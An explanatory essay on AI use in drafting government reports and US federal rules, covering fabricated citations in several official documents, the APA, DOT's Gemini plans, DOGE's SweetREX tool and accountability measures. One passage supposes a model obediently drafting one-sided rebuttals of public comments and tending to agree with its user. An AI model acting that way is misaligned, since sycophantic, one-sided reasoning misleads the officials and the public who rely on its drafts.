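In May 2025, the White House released the *Make America Healthy Again* report, a policy report that set out the administration's view of why American children's health is getting worse and created no legal duties. BioSpace's *Fake Citations Plague RFK Jr.’s MAHA Report* reports that the news outlet NOTUS found that at least seven cited sources did not exist. The Washington Post then found traces in some of the web addresses that ChatGPT leaves when it generates citations. These are stronger evidence of AI use than anything in the court's opinion on the grant notices. The White House blamed formatting problems and replaced the faulty references, but stood by the report's substance.

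The seven missing sources were only 1.3% of the report's 522 references. A reviewer who looked up 50 references at random would have had about a 51% chance of finding at least one of them. Reviewers could easily have missed the problem here with spot checks that would almost certainly have exposed the one in the grant notices.

In Australia, the employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that automatically penalizes welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The department published the report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a law professor there with a book she had not written. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment, which was a serious fault because the review examined whether the system followed the law.

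Deloitte issued a corrected version that October, disclosed that it had used a tool based on GPT-4o, and agreed to repay part of its fee. The department said the recommendations hadn't changed. Rudge observed that the new version sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims were not based on any particular source. A pipeline that fixes its citations after a failed check can also attach real sources to claims that were not based on them, making the result look better supported than it is.

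In August 2025, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a ten-year plan for its schools. CBC found at least 15 citations in it to sources that don't exist. One was to a film supposedly made by the National Film Board of Canada. The same citation appears as a made-up example in a university's guide to formatting references, so a checker who only searched the web for it would have found a match on the university's website. The education department acknowledged possible errors and said it expected the online version to be corrected.

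In the last case, HHS cited real studies in a document sent to Congress in June 2025 to defend its changes to the advice on COVID vaccines. According to Truthout's *Expert Slams HHS Memo as Willful Medical Disinformation on COVID Vaccines*, medical experts said the document distorted some legitimate studies and cited others that were disputed or unpublished. HHS's communications director denied any distortion and said the data spoke for itself. HHS didn't respond when asked who had written the document.

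To settle that dispute, someone who knows the field well has to read the studies, not just search for their titles, then judge what they show and persuade other people. By contrast, the White House had to replace its references to nonexistent studies within days because no one could defend them.

### Why invented references dominate the list

In four of these five cases, the error that attracted attention was an invented or untraceable source. Fabrication is the easiest error to find, since anyone with a search engine can check whether a source exists, and the easiest to prove. These cases therefore don't show that it is the most common error in AI-assisted government documents.

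An omitted exception is much harder to notice. If official guidance on the EU's AI Act left out the exemption for critical infrastructure, a gas supplier that trusted the guidance would pay for an unnecessary impact assessment and have no reason to complain.

Omissions are just as hard to detect. Checking for fake citations would not have revealed any of the gaps in the Labor Department lawyers' tables of state unemployment law.

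A case also gets onto a list of AI incidents only if someone connects it with AI. An invented reference is often enough to suggest AI use, but a misread study looks like carelessness or political spin, so an expert may spot it without anyone asking whether a model wrote the sentence. For example, the experts who criticized the vaccine document complained about distortion and did not raise AI use. If a model did misread those studies, the case would still be missing from a list of AI errors.

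The effect can be large enough to reverse the true pattern. The numbers below are invented, for 1,000 documents drafted with AI:

| Error | Documents that contain it | Chance that someone finds it and blames AI | Cases on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Misread exception | 100 | 2% | 2 |

On the list, invented references are five times as common as misread exceptions. In the documents, they are five times as rare.

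### Why the cases give no error rate

Calculating an error rate also requires the total number of official documents that governments have drafted with AI, which nobody has counted. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, June 2026) collected five cases in which AI-generated text or citations had appeared in official or quasi-official documents. Five cases would be an error rate of 5% if governments had published 100 AI-assisted documents, but 0.05% if they had published 10,000. Either figure would count only the errors that people had found.

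The documents that outsiders check are also not typical. The grant notices threatened programmes with millions of dollars at stake, and the affected organizations had lawyers looking for faults. The *Make America Healthy Again* report was politically contentious, and reporters went through its references. A technical notice on the thickness of plastic film in toys would probably get neither kind of attention. The list could therefore overstate or understate how common errors are. Contentious documents may contain more errors than usual if officials write them in a hurry, but errors in routine documents are more likely to go unnoticed.

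A growing list of known errors is hard to interpret. Officials may be using AI more often, journalists may have learned what to look for, or better tools may have made checking easier. The number of known cases could even rise while the share of documents with errors falls.

The severity of these errors also looks different depending on whether one counts incidents or citations. The grant notices and the *Make America Healthy Again* report each count as one incident, but the share of citations that people couldn't find as cited was 71% in the notices and at least 1.3% in the report. Neither percentage measures how often the rest of the text misstated the law or the evidence.

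To estimate an error rate, researchers would need a random sample of official documents, reliable records of which ones officials had drafted with AI, and reviewers who checked each claim against its source and looked for missing rules. The sample would also need to include documents written without AI, so that researchers could tell how many of the errors AI had added. The Labor Department's tables show that people also leave out many rules when they work without AI.

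## Who answers for rules drafted with AI

When an agency keeps no public record of its AI use, someone harmed by a binding rule may be unable to find out how the agency arrived at it. American law requires agencies to explain their rules, but Congress wrote that requirement in 1946, when only people could write the explanations.

### How a US agency makes a rule

The 1946 law is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). As Aida explains in *Ticking the Boxes*, an agency first publishes a notice of the proposed rule, then takes public comments, and finally publishes the adopted rule with answers to all the significant comments.

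The final rule must also include a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. *Regulatory History and Judicial Review* (Phillips and Moffa, 2026) explains that these statements are no longer concise because courts judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave at the time. Agencies therefore put every reason they might need into the preamble, the explanatory text published with the rule.

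People harmed by a rule can sue, and the court sets the rule aside if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, list the classic ways to fail this test, including ignoring an important aspect of the problem and giving an explanation that contradicts the evidence. An omitted exception or a misread study can therefore be grounds for striking a rule down.

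| Stage | What the agency does | What a model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the proposal | Studies the law and the problem, and chooses a policy | Find outdated rules, summarize research, suggest options |
| Proposal | Publishes the proposed text and the reasons for it | Draft both |
| Comments | Considers what the public sends in | Sort and summarize the comments |
| Final rule | Answers significant comments and gives its final reasons | Draft the answers and the reasons |

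A court can strike down a rule because the agency failed to answer a significant comment, so sorting comments correctly matters. Suppose the Department of Transportation proposes a new brake inspection for freight trains, and a small railway comments that the test would damage an older type of brake. If a model files this comment with 300 others under "concerns about cost", the officials who read the summary won't learn about the damage.

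If the comments raise 40 different significant points, and the summary keeps each with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, the chance that it keeps them all is:

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13, or 13%

Several commenters often make the same point, which gives the model more chances to catch it. But a technical objection like the railway's may come from only one.

Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, suggests running a model on the comments from past rules and comparing its summaries with the agency's own analysis. He also proposes that agencies avoid AI wherever checking the output would take as much work as doing the task. For example, a lawyer can check whether a rule fits one court decision, but would have to redo the research to check a model's claim that it fits all the relevant ones.

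### The presumption of regularity

Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, doubts that this procedure can control AI use that nobody outside the agency can see. Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) gives the abstract of her forthcoming article. A challenger must know that an agency used AI in a rule before arguing that the agency misused it. But agencies don't acknowledge AI use in particular rules, and AI-written text can pass for human writing.

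Courts also tend not to investigate how or why an agency wrote a rule, because of the presumption of regularity. Kranz (2025), in *When Government Gets It Right*, describes the presumption as courts' ordinary willingness to trust what an agency tells them about its process and reasons. Dooling thinks this trust might have been acceptable when people could reasonably assume that agencies controlled the writing of their own rules. The use of contractors had already weakened that assumption, and she thinks AI destroys it.

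In *Ghostwriting the Government*, Dooling (2025) argues that officials with a legal duty to reason can breach it by letting someone else write for them, because writing and thinking are closely connected. In *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, she gives the example of judges who discover while drafting an opinion that their first view of the case doesn't work. She thinks even editing an outsider's draft can breach the duty, since an editor easily accepts its framing, and she counts AI as an outsider. She doesn't object to many other uses of AI, such as searching for regulations that refer to repealed statutes.

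Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, see less of a legal barrier. The APA doesn't prohibit computational tools, and agencies already hire contractors to read and summarize comments. If an agency publishes a rule with supporting evidence, responses to the major objections and a coherent explanation, they think a court is unlikely to ask how the agency used AI, unless something else makes the judge suspicious.

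The two sides disagree about whether people at the agency must do the reasoning themselves or whether it is enough for the published reasons to be sound. Dooling and Ascher list this as an open question in *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between*, the closing essay in a series on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment. If only the published reasons matter, secret AI use is a problem mainly when it hides errors. But if people must do the reasoning, an agency could break the law by issuing a rule that contains no errors, and a challenger would find the violation very hard to prove.

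Known cases support only part of Dooling's argument. The challengers to the teen pregnancy prevention notices didn't need to know who had written the footnotes, because anyone could look up the sources. But an AI-written preamble with real, relevant citations would give a challenger no such clue. The public learned about the largest AI drafting plans from leaked slides and anonymous staff. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that DOT had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, but didn't identify the rule, so an airline couldn't have used the report to challenge it.

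Kranz notes that courts have begun to question the presumption. An obviously false citation might lead a judge to drop the presumption, so agencies that use AI carelessly will probably face more scrutiny than those that check only their footnotes.

### What agencies are doing

ProPublica's report draws on DOT records and interviews with six employees. In December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 DOT employees that Google's Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. He had Gemini produce a sample proposal from a few keywords. One employee recalled that the document seemed to lack the rule text that goes into the Code of Federal Regulations.

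In January, DOT's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that getting a draft rule out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. He wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. According to meeting notes, he said "We want good enough" and "we're flooding the zone". Two technology officials elsewhere in the administration doubted DOT's claim to be leading a wider federal effort, and one called it marketing.

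Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which has since disbanded, planned to rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026. According to Ascher and Lewis, the plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal and 0.01 seconds of review per comment. They write that the expected flood of proposals had not appeared.

DOGE used a tool called SweetREX, which runs mainly on Gemini. Goodwin and Salem's *FAR from the APA*, published in Notice & Comment, reports that the tool reviewed more than a thousand sections of the housing department's regulations. DOGE also reportedly used it to write all the deregulatory proposals at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Staff had to justify in writing any disagreement with the tool's recommendations, which were otherwise presumed correct.

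Comment analysis is a more modest use of AI. According to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether each comment supports, opposes or is neutral on a proposed rule. DOT uses AI to categorize comments and detect their sentiment. Labeling the railway's comment "opposes" would be correct, but nobody would learn about the brakes from that label. According to Ascher and Lewis, the Environmental Protection Agency also plans to sort comments with AI and says people will still supervise the whole process.

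### The policies that apply

The main federal policy is an April 2025 memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets extra requirements for "high-impact" AI. According to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, the memo counts AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before deployment, assess their impact, provide human oversight and offer remedies to people affected by the decisions, according to the National Law Review. Agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses.

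A safety rule clearly affects safety, but an agency could argue that the model's output was not "a principal basis" for the decision because officials chose the policy and the model only wrote the explanation. That argument would be awkward to defend, because a court reviews the explanation.

In its AI policy, the Department of Transportation (2026) promises to keep AI records for as long as the National Archives requires, and to strengthen oversight as the frequency, persistence and impact of AI use grow. It also publishes an inventory of its AI uses, the *DOT Consolidated Super Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026), last updated in October. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) An inventory can show that a department sorts comments with AI, but someone challenging a rule needs to know how AI was used in that rule.

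The United Kingdom started with even fewer restrictions. Dooling and Ascher, summarizing an essay by Tomlinson and McGurk, write that the British government began with a "pro-innovation" strategy that explicitly avoided regulating its own use of AI, and has only recently begun to develop legal policy that recognizes the risks. Britain also has no general equivalent of the APA's notice-and-comment procedure, so a British challenger may find it harder to identify a legal duty that AI drafting breaches, even if the department admits to using AI.

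### Faster drafting and weaker reasons

AI can help agencies find law that people have missed, as STARA did with state unemployment insurance. A similar search could help an agency find conflicts with other rules before it publishes a new one. Ascher also suggests using models to generate arguments against a proposal while staff can still change it.

In *AI-Generated Regulation*, Raso (2025) found that models showed promise at summarizing comments, which could save time and make staff less likely to overlook important ones. But the models weren't ready to draft rules. The policies they proposed depended too much on how many comments supported a position, and the reasoning they gave was cursory. Relying on the number of comments would have been a serious fault in the railway example, where one technical comment mattered more than 300 about cost. Raso's findings were published in January 2025,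 and newer models probably do better.

One objection to faster drafting is that human review can become a formality. In experiments, reviewers caught many of an AI assistant's mistakes, but they worked from a short checklist, while a proposed rule can involve decades of earlier regulations and court decisions. Ascher argues that an agency should base the number of drafts it produces on how many its staff can properly review.

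DOT also has fewer experts to do this. ProPublica found that the agency had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since the start of Trump's second term. The administration's staff cuts caused these losses, not AI, but some of the people who left might have noticed the problem with the brakes. If DOT treats drafting software as a reason not to replace them, it will have fewer people who can tell when the software is wrong.

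AI also makes it easier to write reasons after the decision, which agencies already do without it. Jones and Ünel say that agencies essentially finish many rules before they take comments, then use the final version to protect themselves against lawsuits. Aida worries that an agency could tell a model to "rebut and reject all critical comments". A junior lawyer given the same instruction might start to have doubts while writing the reply, but a model is more likely to do as it is told. Even a neutral prompt could produce a one-sided draft if the model tends to agree with its user.

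In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026) predicts that unless agencies' incentives change, they will use AI to produce better-looking justifications rather than better decisions. Aida adds that making the procedure easier to comply with could weaken the case for reforming it, even if it no longer improves the rules.

### When published errors become sources

An agency's mistake can spread if other pipelines treat the published document as a reliable source. Suppose a preamble says that the brake test is unnecessary for trains with fewer than 50 cars, but the figure in the study it cites is 15. A year later, another agency's pipeline retrieves the preamble, ranks it highly because it is official, and repeats the figure with an accurate citation. A third pipeline then finds two government documents with the same figure. Each citation after the first would pass a fidelity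 check, and only someone who went back to the study would find the mistake.

Researchers and journalists have observed several parts of this process separately. Governments have published invented sources, official web pages have given wrong dates, and AI models have relied heavily on a single blog post to answer a legal question. But the full cycle, in which one agency's AI error passes through another pipeline into a new rule, is still a prediction. It would be difficult to detect without a record of the sources each pipeline had used.

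Corrections may not stop the error from spreading, because a pipeline may retrieve an old copy of the page that lacks the correction notice.

### One model in several roles

The same model family may draft a rule, help people comment on it and check the final version. DOT's drafting plan already uses Gemini, as do SweetREX and the FDA's assistant, Elsa. DOGE's plan would have automated research, writing and comment analysis together. The public can use the same models, and Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* describes how quickly a chatbot could reverse the position of a comment it had written.

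If the model that drafts the brake rule lacks information about the older brakes, it may also fail to warn a railway that asks for help with a comment, and miss the problem again in the final check. Suppose it misses the problem 10% of the time in each role. All three failures would occur together in 0.1% of cases if they were independent, but in 10% if the model always failed in the same cases.

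In tests, different models often make the same mistakes, and one model used three times would probably repeat its mistakes even more often. This risk is also a prediction, since nobody has yet documented a rule that went wrong because one model family handled every role. Aida warns that the comment process could turn into machines talking to each other. ProPublica reports that Justin Ubert, a cybersecurity official at DOT's transit agency, also expects people to end up monitoring "AI-to-AI interactions", but he seemed to regard this as progress.

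### Making someone answerable

The agency is legally responsible for its rules. A federal appeals court wrote in 1981 that responsibility for a policy decision "remains with the agency rather than the computer". But an agency may have thousands of employees, and the public rarely knows which of them wrote a rule. Several methods can make responsibility easier to trace, though there is little evidence on how well they work for real rules.

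Ascher argues in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* that existing law may require some disclosure of AI use, because agencies have to reveal the critical facts behind a proposed rule and explain the computer models they use. His organization submitted a comment on one proposed rule asking whether the agency had used AI, which product and prompts it used, and how staff checked the output. Even if the law doesn't require disclosure, the agency probably has to give a reasoned response to such a comment.

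A lawsuit could backfire, though. Dooling and Ascher summarize a warning from the scholar Adam Crews that a court asked to extend an old disclosure decision to cover AI might overturn the decision instead.

Readers would find it more useful to know whether a model sorted the comments, suggested the policy or wrote the reasons than to see a general statement that "staff used AI", which would soon appear on almost every rule and give them very little information. Jones and Ünel would also let the public comment on the choice of model and on how the agency manages its risks.

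A log of the prompts, retrieved passages and intermediate notes could show whether someone told the model to reject every objection, or which step left out an exception. The log needs to include copies of the passages, because web pages change. DOT's policy covers keeping records, but someone challenging a rule also needs access to them.

Contracts can limit what the government is able to record. According to Goodwin and Salem, agencies buy most of their AI under rules for ordinary commercial products, which make it hard to demand training data or audit logs from the vendor. They recommend a slower process in which the agency can negotiate these terms. In the meantime, an agency can at least save its prompts and the answers it receives.

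A signature is useful only if the person signing has the time and freedom to disagree. SweetREX discouraged disagreement by making staff explain in writing when they disagreed but not when they agreed. An agency could instead require a named official to sign off on the rule and record, for each exemption, deadline and safety limit, which source they read and why it supports the rule. Dooling would probably still object, because the official would be starting from someone else's draft.

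**Independent checking.** Disclosure and logs help outsiders find out how an agency made a rule, but a separate check is more likely to catch errors before they do harm. The checker should be someone who did not work on the draft. Before reading it, they should search for the relevant law, preferably using a different model or none. They should also read a sample of the original comments, including some that the agency's model marked as unimportant. An agency that drafts a rule in 20 minutes could spend three weeks checking it and still meet DOT's 30-day goal.
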